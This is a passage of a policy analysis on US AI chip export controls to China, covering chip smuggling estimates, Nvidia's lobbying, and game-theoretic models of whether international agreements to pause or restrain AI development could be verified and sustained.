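Chinese developers had few good alternatives when the controls began. Nvidia then held 90 percent of China's market for AI computing, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2025. Epoch AI considered that supply too small to train the largest models, because it was spread over many developers and had a high defect rate. A developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but it then needs more electricity and more engineering to make them work together. Switching is also harder because developers have written much of their code for Nvidia's systems.

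IFP estimated that a training cluster built from the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, would cost about 20 percent more than a cluster with the same peak performance and memory bandwidth built from the more advanced B300. If Chinese laboratories could buy the B30A legally, state subsidies could easily cover that difference, and the laboratories could train on machines as powerful as those of their American rivals at a similar cost.

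Some buyers without that access pay far more. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that in November 2026 sellers there were openly offering servers with banned B300 chips for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. That implies an American price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000 and a markup of more than $2.7 million per server. By comparison, an importer of Russian crude was saving about 6 percent at the time.

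These are asking prices from the top of the range, in a small market supplied by the most determined sellers. The premium would largely disappear if China could import B300s freely, so multiplying it by all Chinese demand would greatly exaggerate what the controls cost Chinese developers. But the premium shows that some buyers either expect a server to earn them several times its normal price or cannot wait for a substitute.

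Nvidia sells the server to the first customer at something like the normal price, and the brokers, freight companies and front companies that handle it afterwards share this premium. Some of the demand may come from outside China. A vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*.

### How many chips reach China illegally

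Estimates of smuggling have risen as investigators have uncovered more cases. In a working paper, CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips for 2024 and 2025 together.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate of how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China. It measures this in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Indictments and investigative reporting alone suggest nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI gives a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

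The smuggled share depends on what counts as China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates of the total, 2.7 million H100-equivalents from counting chips and 2.8 million from adding up the workloads that Chinese companies run. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of either total. The chip count includes Western cloud services that Chinese companies use, which raises the total and lowers the smuggled share.

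China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a sign of smuggling. The trade data cover one route and only the shipments that Chinese customs recorded, so they cannot test the larger totals.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes an alleged network that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, or about $31,000 a chip. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. In a late-2025 audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it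 had located "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

At those prices, 450,000 smuggled chips would have been worth about $14 billion to $15 billion over two years, before any markup inside China. This estimate is rough because prices vary between models, but it suggests that Nvidia earned several billion dollars a year from chips that went to China illegally, whether or not it knew where they were going. By comparison, Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had legally entered mainland China by November 2026. Nvidia also sold chips to companies abroad that rented them lawfully to Chinese customers.

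Nvidia's reported Chinese revenue therefore leaves out some of its income from Chinese demand. This changes which measures the company has most reason to resist. Ending the last licensed sales would cost it about $2.4 billion a quarter, but strict enforcement against smuggling and foreign rentals could affect sales it records under other countries.

### Chips and oil compared

| | Sanctioned oil | Restricted AI chips |
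|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Iraq's state marketer or several Russian producers, with many other countries selling similar crude | Mainly Nvidia, with AMD well behind |
| Buyers | 248 companies in the oil-for-food programme; large Indian and Chinese refiners for Russian crude | Ten approved Chinese companies for the H200, plus an unknown number on the black market |
| Who keeps the gain | Traders, shippers and refiners, with a little left for consumers | Nvidia on legal sales, smugglers on the markup, and Chinese developers through better models |
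| Substitutes | Close, except during a supply crisis | Weak in 2025, but improving |
| Can the gain be recovered later? | Mostly, because the oil stays in the ground | Mostly not, unless another customer buys the chip now |

The situation in the last row makes delay more expensive for a chip seller, because old chips lose value with every new release. Nvidia has already begun shipping Vera Rubin systems, which are two generations newer than the Hopper chips in Hong Kong.

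A lost customer may also be hard to win back, because a developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips will not necessarily return to Nvidia if the controls are lifted. Huang has long argued that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. His argument serves Nvidia's interests, but some evidence supports it. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model with a feature designed for Chinese-made chips, and Chinese officials were pressing companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

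This could make Nvidia's pressure on Washington strongest in the early years, while it can still keep the market. If Chinese suppliers take most of that market, an exception will be worth less to Nvidia, and G may fall. A sanctioned oilfield, by contrast, remains attractive for as long as it holds oil.

### One company to persuade and one to watch

Nvidia has a strong motive to seek exceptions because it would receive so much of the gain. If full access to China would bring it $37 billion a year in gross profit, raising the chance of that access by one percentage point would be worth $370 million a year, far more than companies normally spend on lobbying. Under the scarcity calculation, it would still be worth about $75 million a year. Nvidia also has less of a free-rider problem than oil companies do. Each of the 248 buyers of Iraqi crude could leave the campaigning to the others and still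 benefit if the sanctions ended. Nvidia would receive most of the benefit of its own campaign, although AMD and the Chinese buyers would gain too. It can easily afford to campaign, having earned $65.3 billion in net income in a single quarter.

But Nvidia has little reason to break the rules openly. A serious penalty could disrupt a business that earns nearly all of its reported revenue outside China. Like the Russian companies with contracts for Iraqi oilfields, Nvidia does better by asking the government to change the rule than by violating it. The most likely form of defection is therefore an exception granted by the American government.

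Having so few sellers also makes the rule easier to enforce. An official tracing advanced AI chips can start with one manufacturer's customer records, whereas oil-for-food investigators had to examine hundreds of oil buyers and thousands of suppliers of goods. Nvidia can also impose its own conditions because its customers have few alternatives. An oil trader who tried this would lose the customer to another trader. In autumn 2026, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51 percent of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

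Nvidia's board seems to accept that the government will shape its market. Harvey Jones, its new chair, said in November 2026 that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A company with that outlook may cooperate with enforcement to protect its other sales.

So far this advantage has been only partly realised. Hundreds of thousands of chips reached China illegally even though nearly all of them came from one company. After the first sale, the chips pass through server makers, cloud companies and resellers, and there are far more of those to watch. In March 2026, for example, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. In most of the alleged cases that Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered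 and received far more chips than it had any clear use for. Nvidia was well placed to question such orders, but it also stood to make about 75 cents of gross profit on every dollar of sales.

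## How the cost of restraint changes as AI grows more valuable

States and companies that comply with an AI agreement give up what they could gain by selling, buying or building AI. The claim that this opportunity cost rises as AI earns more is well supported. The higher cost should make members tire of enforcement sooner than members of an oil embargo, but only under certain conditions, because the harm from a collapsed agreement can grow along with the gain from leaving it.

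### What AI earns and what a pause would cost

The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI developers, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Their combined revenue had already tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. But annualized figures extrapolate recent sales to a full year and are easy to get wrong. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's at $50 billion in October, well below earlier reports. OpenAI's quarterly revenue, which involves no extrapolation, reached $10 billion between July and September, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

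Investment is larger still. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX*. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. That is more than 2 percent of US GDP, although some of the money goes abroad and some pays for things other than AI.

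The effect on economic growth is smaller than these sums suggest. By the government's first estimate, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter, and investment in information-processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). But much of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated. Using revised figures, the economist Menzie Chinn found that AI-related investment added about as much to growth as AI-related imports took away (Econbrowser, *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, 2026). His calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, so the net effect was probably positive. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points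 to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). Investment alone can add that much even if the net effect after imports is modest.

AI construction also takes workers and materials away from other projects. Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that some businesses cannot find construction workers and that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Housing investment fell at a 3.3 percent rate in the third quarter. Rainey (2026) attributes this decline in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* to competition from data centres, though high mortgage rates also played a part. If an agreement slowed AI construction, some of these workers and materials would return to other uses, so the country would lose less than the AI companies would.

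A restraint agreement would not necessarily reduce most of today's revenue either. If it only stopped companies from building more capable models, they could keep selling the ones they have. They would mainly lose the growth they expected from better models. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its latest quarterly revenue, annualized, and Anthropic was aiming for a stock market debut at $1.4 trillion. Investors pay these prices largely for products that don't exist yet, so a pause would hurt them much more than it would hurt the companies' current customers.

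A denial coalition gives up even less, because its own developers remain free to build. Nvidia's licensed sales to China, for instance, had shrunk to about 2 percent of its revenue by autumn 2026.

### When growth makes compliance harder

A repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice each period, shows why a rising opportunity cost is not enough to cause fatigue. The numbers in the version below are illustrative, not estimates.

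Suppose that a member defects and gains G in every period until the others respond, which takes them d periods. The agreement then collapses, and the defector loses L in every later period. The discount factor δ measures its patience. With δ = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. The discounted gains and losses are

gains = G × (1 − δᵈ) / (1 − δ)

losses = L × δᵈ / (1 − δ)

The member complies if the losses are at least as large as the gains, that is, if

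L/G ≥ (1 − δᵈ) / δᵈ

The earlier inequality, G < p × L, allowed for the possibility that the coalition might survive a defection, but here a defection always makes it collapse after a delay. The table gives the lowest ratio of L to G that keeps a member with δ = 0.9 in the agreement.

| Periods before the others respond | G and L constant | G and L both grow 5% a period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
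| 2 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1.32 | 0.57 |

A member's choice between complying and defecting depends only on the ratio of the gain from defecting to the loss from the agreement's collapse. If AI became ten times as valuable and both rose tenfold, the choice would stay the same.

Steady growth in both actually makes compliance easier. It has the same effect as more patience, because δ is replaced by 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. With a delay of four periods, the threshold then falls from 0.52 to 0.25. A defector collects its gains early, while the stakes are still small, and suffers its losses later, when they are larger. (The formula breaks down if growth stays above about 11 percent a period for ever, since the future losses become infinite. No industry can keep that up, so AI's recent growth rates are no use as inputs.)

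Fatigue does set in when G grows faster than L. Suppose G grows by 10 percent a period and L by 5 percent, L starts at half of G, and the others again need four periods to respond. The member then complies as long as the ratio of L to G stays above a threshold of about 0.27. The ratio starts at 0.5 but shrinks by about 4.5 percent each period and drops below the threshold after 13 periods. The agreement could end sooner, because a member that foresees a collapse has less to lose by leaving shortly before it.

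Enforcement fatigue could set in faster if most of AI's new value came from ordinary commerce. A chip seller would forgo more revenue each year, while the danger from a rival's AI stayed about the same. If the value came instead from cyber operations, weapons design or faster research, that danger would grow too. It is therefore hard to predict from AI revenue alone whether a coalition will tire of enforcement.

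Slower detection weakens restraint as much as a change in the stakes does. Lengthening the delay from one period to four raises the threshold almost fivefold, even if G and L stay the same. Impatience weakens restraint even more. For a minister who expects to leave office soon and has a δ of 0.7, the threshold with a four-period delay is 3.2, and 5 percent growth lowers it only to 2.4.

### Violations that leave nobody to punish them

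All of this assumes that the other members can still hurt the defector when they respond. If a violation gives the defector a decisive lead, so that rivals can neither catch up nor retaliate, it avoids the losses and the condition fails at any value of L. Buying embargoed oil does not give a country such a lead, but a secret AI programme might if the system it produced could speed up further research or disable an opponent's defences.

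Security also depends on relative position, which commercial measures of AI's value leave out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses a state's security as

U = own AI capability − ψ × rival's AI capability

where ψ is a positive number that measures the intensity of the rivalry. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure as its rival moves ahead, and the paper concludes that both will cut safety work to the bare minimum to go faster. That result describes states without an agreement. The same formula makes a joint pause look cheap. If ψ is 1 and both states stop, the difference between them stays where it was and neither loses any security. A state that cares mainly about relative position gives up little while the agreement holds, but has a great deal to fear from a partner that cheats.

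*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Verification calms the race while both sides are far from the goal, but near the end, a laggard that learns its rival is close may rush out an unsafe system rather than lose its position for good. The paper proposes sharing the prize, since rushing only makes sense if the winner takes everything.

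### Gan's shrinking response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI pause could become harder to sustain even if nobody changes their mind about its value. It focuses on the response window, the time left to act on a rival's secret violation.

Suppose two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader, but it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress initially comes from copying the leader's advances, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more compute and catches up faster. It would need 8.61 months if it started after one year and 5.74 months if it started after two, even though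 the visible gap between the countries had not changed.

Gan then asks what monitoring would deter such cheating. Each country receives:

- 2.5 if both comply
- 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time
- 1.0 if both race openly
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

If monitors discover a violation in time, the victim restarts its own programme and both countries end up in the race. A country that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if it is caught in time and 3.2 if it is not. It will comply if the expected value of cheating is no more than 2.5, the payoff from complying, which requires only a 32 percent chance of detection within the window. The figure is low because detection at that rate only removes the incentive to cheat. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

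As the window shortens, the monitors have to find violations faster to keep the chance of detection at 32 percent. They need a rate of 0.032 findings a month at the start of the pause and more than twice that by month 24. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and monitoring costs each of them 27 times the monthly rate, so neither will pay for more than about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, deterrence needs a window of at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. In other coalitions, this would be called fatigue caused by the rising cost of enforcement.

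The date is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
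| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

The model stops applying at month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a cheater could catch up. Gan assumes a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries comply, and cuts it to 6.8 percent if the follower matches the leader's safety research. This makes cooperation slightly more valuable and cheating slightly less tempting. Equal compute is less encouraging, because a follower still six months behind could then catch up in only 4.4 months. Even so, an agreement between countries with equal compute could begin at half the monitoring cost.

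Gan chose the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring for the example, so none of these dates is a forecast. Gan also acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The monitoring cost covers only resources. It would be higher if inspectors also learned military secrets, and doubling it is enough to rule out the agreement. What counts as a decisive violation is also an assumption. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the frozen leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field if it restarted on schedule. Cheating would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

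Gan also holds the value of AI to each country fixed, but in the opportunity cost argument that value changes. Putting other values into the same equations gives a rough test. The baseline assigns 1 to a country's survival and a further 4 to full strategic control, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out. If only the value of control changes, to 8, cooperation ends around month 11 instead of month 18.9. If the value of survival doubles too, it ends around month 19. This agrees with the repeated game, in which growth did harm only when the prize grew faster than the losses. At much higher values the effect reverses. With control worth 20 and survival still worth 1, the agreement lasts until about month 20, because the cost of monitoring stays the same and the countries can afford much more of it.

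The level of danger has a similarly uneven effect. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent in a race, twice the figure in the baseline game, and 2.3 percent over a completed 36-month pause. With those risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond by restarting would not be credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

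The clock runs because compute accumulates, and spending by the four American technology companies shows how quickly it can. An agreement could stop the clock by also freezing the number of chips. But companies need chips to serve customers, so a freeze would reduce their current revenue and raise the opportunity cost of restraint. Even without a freeze, companies might buy fewer chips if they had no better models to train, which would slow the clock. Gan treats the growth of compute as given and doesn't account for this possibility.

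The model also covers only one review of the agreement at a time. Gan notes that countries expecting to renew it repeatedly might cooperate more easily, because each would have future benefits to lose. The repeated game includes that advantage but not the shrinking window, whereas a real agreement would have both.

### Agreeing before the winner is known

States may find it easier to accept limits while they don't know who would win without them, a condition philosophers call a veil of ignorance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever country first developed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having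 all of them.

The preference depends on diminishing returns. A government that valued every unit of power equally would be indifferent between the two options. If the value of power rose with its square root, the government would accept a guaranteed 4 percent in place of the 20 percent chance. Governments probably value wealth this way but may not value military superiority this way, since a small lead can be worth more than a large amount of either side's capability.

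*Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) models a domestic version of the problem. A legislature must decide whether to build a railway through two regions, which would share the cost. A large firm will then open a factory in one of them but has not announced which. Representatives of both regions can support the railway while each might get the factory. Once the firm announces its choice, the region without the factory has reason to oppose the railway. The representatives therefore agree to approve it earlier than they otherwise would.

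Very high stakes might even make restraint more attractive, contrary to the opportunity cost argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if well-managed AI made everyone enormously richer, leaders would care more about reaching that outcome and less about getting a slightly bigger share. A country with a modest fraction of a vastly larger economy could be better off than one that had won a destructive race. This argument works best for an agreement that postpones AI's benefits and then shares them, because an agreement that simply banned AI would leave no larger economy to share.

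Enforcement is difficult because states sign while the outcome is uncertain but have to keep enforcing after one of them has become the favourite. In Gan's model, cooperation ends in month 10.8 if the leader can expect 55 percent of strategic control in an open race instead of half, and in month 2.9 if it can expect 60 percent. The weaker side abandons cooperation because it gains less from keeping the peace and just as much as before from a successful breakout. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about the stronger side, which has no reason to share once it has won. In both cases, a promise made under uncertainty needs some mechanism that binds the parties later, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that a credible one would be very hard to build.

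### How verification reduces the reward for defecting first

Verification is the most direct way to lower G in a restraint agreement, because a violation that rivals discover quickly gives only a small head start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) develops this argument. The guarantees are secure processors attached to AI chips, which could prove how a chip is used or block forbidden uses.

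In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. If one side defects, the other abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out, and an open race follows. Neither side defects as long as

V × (1 − r) × w < 1

where V is the value of winning the race, r is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and w is the chance that the first defector wins if it does not. With V at 1.5 and r at 10 percent, the agreement is stable if w is below 74 percent. Defection would then appeal only to a side that expected to win about three times out of four. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection could keep w well below that, and fairly close to the 50 percent of an even race.

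The result depends heavily on V, the value of AI. If V is 2, the limit on w drops from 74 percent to 56 percent, which leaves room for only a slight head start. Above about 2.2, defection is worthwhile even with no head start, and verification cannot sustain the agreement. A greater danger can offset the higher value, since raising r to a third at V = 2 brings the limit back to about 75 percent. The inequality also implies that if r exceeds 1 − 1/V, defection is not worthwhile however large the head start. This threshold rises from one in three at V = 1.5 to nine in ten at V = 10. (The report prints it as 1/V, which is correct only when V is 2 and would wrongly imply that a higher V makes agreement easier.)

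Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable middle value. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put V anywhere from 2 to 10, and one content with what it had would put it near 1. They also treat defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. Most states would probably rather lose to another country than lose to an AI system or suffer a nuclear war, and to that extent the model understates the temptation to race.

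The kind of verification matters too. If inspectors only watch, each side keeps chips that it can redirect at once, so a victim can respond as soon as it learns of a violation. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, casual violations become much harder. But a state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could race ahead while its rivals' chips remained restricted, which could give a successful cheat a larger w. With monitoring alone, the unrestricted compute could allow a very fast race if the agreement broke down.

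It is uncertain how soon governments could have any of this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed the main methods and found that the vast majority needed years of research before anyone could use them. Physical inspection was the exception, since inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres. A violator could respond by spreading a forbidden training run across many small sites, so inspectors might have to cover those as well, at greater expense. One version of the secure processor looked more promising because it could be designed and tested in under two years and possibly fitted to chips already in use. An agreement signed before such devices were ready would have to rely on the more intrusive methods in its first years, when the parties had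 the least experience of trusting each other.

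## How chip companies lobby against export controls

Even as what a country gives up through restraint grows, enforcement weakens only if someone lobbies the government over that loss. Nvidia has done most of this lobbying against the American chip controls. It campaigned against one bill in 2025 and won, then campaigned against further bills in 2026 and was close to losing by December.

### Why a few companies organise more easily than the public

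The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who paid nothing towards it, so each member would rather leave the work to the others. One member will still pay for a successful campaign alone if

F × V > C

where V is the value of success to the whole group, F is that member's share and C is the cost of the campaign. Small groups organise more easily because F is larger.

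If an export control prevented $100 billion of harm to American security each year (an illustrative figure), the benefit spread evenly over some 340 million people would be about $290 each. That is too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist, and one more letter to a senator would hardly change the odds of keeping the control. Nvidia would collect most of the profit from reopened sales to China, so it can pay for a lobbying campaign by itself, even if the control is worth more to the country than the lost sales are to Nvidia.

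Nvidia can also measure its losses from export controls. When Washington restricted exports of the H20 chip, the company valued its unsold stock at $5.5 billion. Nobody can estimate as confidently what a Chinese laboratory would have done with those chips, so legislators have to weigh a reported loss against a judgement about harm that may never happen.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*, a seller would have had to certify that it had given US customers a right of first refusal. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the effort, and the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee backed him. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual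 defence bill, passed on 9 October, but the House version had nothing comparable.

Supporters of the provision included legislators worried about China, AI safety advocates, and two of Nvidia's largest customers, Microsoft and Amazon, which would have gained priority over their Chinese rivals. Nvidia and the White House opposed it. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, urged senators to take it out.

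Supporters of the bill argued that American companies were short of chips and should not have to wait behind Chinese ones. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) quotes them calling the bill "a measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution". Many also wanted to keep the chips from strengthening China's economy and military.

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* argues that the shortage did not exist, citing Nvidia's assurance that it never deprived American customers of chips and a White House official's statement in July 2025 that chips were plentiful. The bill would also have covered weaker chips that Nvidia was otherwise free to sell, which CSIS considers protectionism. The paper also argues that licensing paperwork would have slowed deliveries to everyone, and that the delays would have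 helped Huawei win orders.

The claim that there was no shortage is a weaker argument for Nvidia than it seems. If American customers never had to wait, Nvidia could have given the certification easily, and the bill would have added little beyond paperwork and delay. If they did have to wait, Nvidia would have lost some sales in China, but American buyers would have received chips sooner. The objection about weaker chips is more persuasive. Few American companies wanted an H20, so a right of first refusal on it would have slowed exports without helping many American buyers.

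In early December 2025 congressional negotiators left the measure out of the final defence bill, so no member of Congress had to vote publicly for selling chips to China. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes the omission as a major win for Nvidia and a loss for Microsoft and Amazon. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Washington that week and spoke to reporters outside the House Speaker's office.

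### What Nvidia spends

Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025. Figures from Legis1, a website that tracks Congress, imply that its in-house lobbyists spent about $1.9 million in the decade to the end of 2024. Nvidia spent about the same amount in the third quarter of 2025 alone, when the Senate was debating the GAIN AI Act. Its filings named the defence bill and the Chip Security Act, a proposal to track exported chips.

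Other estimates for Nvidia are higher. CBS News put the total at $10.5 million, but Pritchard could not trace $3.7 million of that (*NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, 2026).

Even after the increase, Nvidia spent far less than other large technology companies. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Meta spent $26.3 million in 2025, Amazon $17.9 million, Alphabet $13.1 million and Microsoft $9.4 million. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million. These totals cover all of each company's lobbying, from antitrust to data centres, so they don't show how much it spent on export controls.

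Nvidia's lobbying spending leveled off in 2026. In the second quarter it spent $1.25 million, about its quarterly average for 2025, while Anthropic spent $1.97 million and Meta $5.99 million (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). But in August Nvidia formed a political action committee, which lets a company's employees pool donations to candidates (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*).

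In the third quarter, the latest for which there are figures, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 22 percent more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's figures add up to $4.4 million. The two counts must differ in what they include, perhaps payments to outside lobbying firms. Nvidia's share of the increase is not clear from the combined total.

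Nvidia spends very little on lobbying relative to what it has at stake. Even on the low estimate given earlier, raising the chance of full access to China by one percentage point was worth about 15 times its 2025 lobbying budget. Perhaps spending more would have gained it little extra influence, or perhaps it had a better way to influence policy.

### Access to the president

Nvidia's most effective lobbying route was probably through Donald Trump. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, met him several times in 2025, and the president decided to let Nvidia sell China the H20 that summer and the H200 in December. The Commerce Department grants export licences without a vote in Congress, under rules that the administration can rewrite, so persuading the president can achieve more than persuading dozens of senators. The president can also overrule other officials. When Trump said he was open to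 selling China a reduced version of the Blackwell chip, members of his cabinet objected, and a company without access to him would have had to win them over first.

The White House also lobbies Congress, and worked against the GAIN AI Act. A president's request influences his party's leaders more than a chip company's does, but Nvidia's filings don't include the White House's lobbying.

Huang kept this access through 2026. In September, he and Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, attended a state dinner for President Xi Jinping. Huang told senators that when he stepped down briefly in November, Trump called him twice and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

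Frequent meetings with a president are limited evidence of influence, because he also meets more often with people he already agrees with. Sacks had his own reasons for wanting American chips to dominate world markets, and the administration had scrapped the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before Nvidia's lobbying peaked. Access may have helped Nvidia mainly by getting it more favourable details and timing.

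### The bills of 2026

After the GAIN AI Act failed, its supporters returned with measures that would write controls into law. By July 2026 they were moving to put three of them into the next defence bill, and Beijing objected to the plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each would do:

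- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track where their exported AI chips are, or monitor stocks of them, under rules set by the Commerce Department.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those made by allied companies such as ASML.

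The existing rules already barred Blackwell exports to China, so the first bill would block no sales that Nvidia was then allowed to make. It would mainly take the decision on those exports away from the president, which would make access to him much less valuable.

In September, Nvidia and AMD tried the method that had worked in 2025, pressing the White House and senior Commerce officials to get the provisions removed or softened (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). Both companies repeated Huang's argument that strict limits help Chinese chipmakers. Some conservatives took their side. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress to pass a defence bill without the chip measures.

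The politics changed in November, when Huang left his post as Nvidia's CEO over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of smuggling allegations. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information. House Speaker Mike Johnson soon spoke of a growing consensus for limits on chip exports (CNA, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). When Nvidia reinstated Huang later that month, members of both parties called for tighter restrictions (Reuters, *US legislators criticise Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026).

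Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last legislator's approval the package needed on 3 December, shortly before his committee questioned Huang. "Profit will never come before patriotism", he said at the hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supported all three measures. Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill.

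A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. The bill includes all three measures and would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips. It was not yet law, but the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so it would be hard for opponents of the chip measures to vote the bill down or for the president to veto it.

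Even so, the negotiators had made concessions. The MATCH Act originally banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new version lets them do so with American permission. Nvidia also made a concession a week before the text came out, saying it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can track its chips for government audits.

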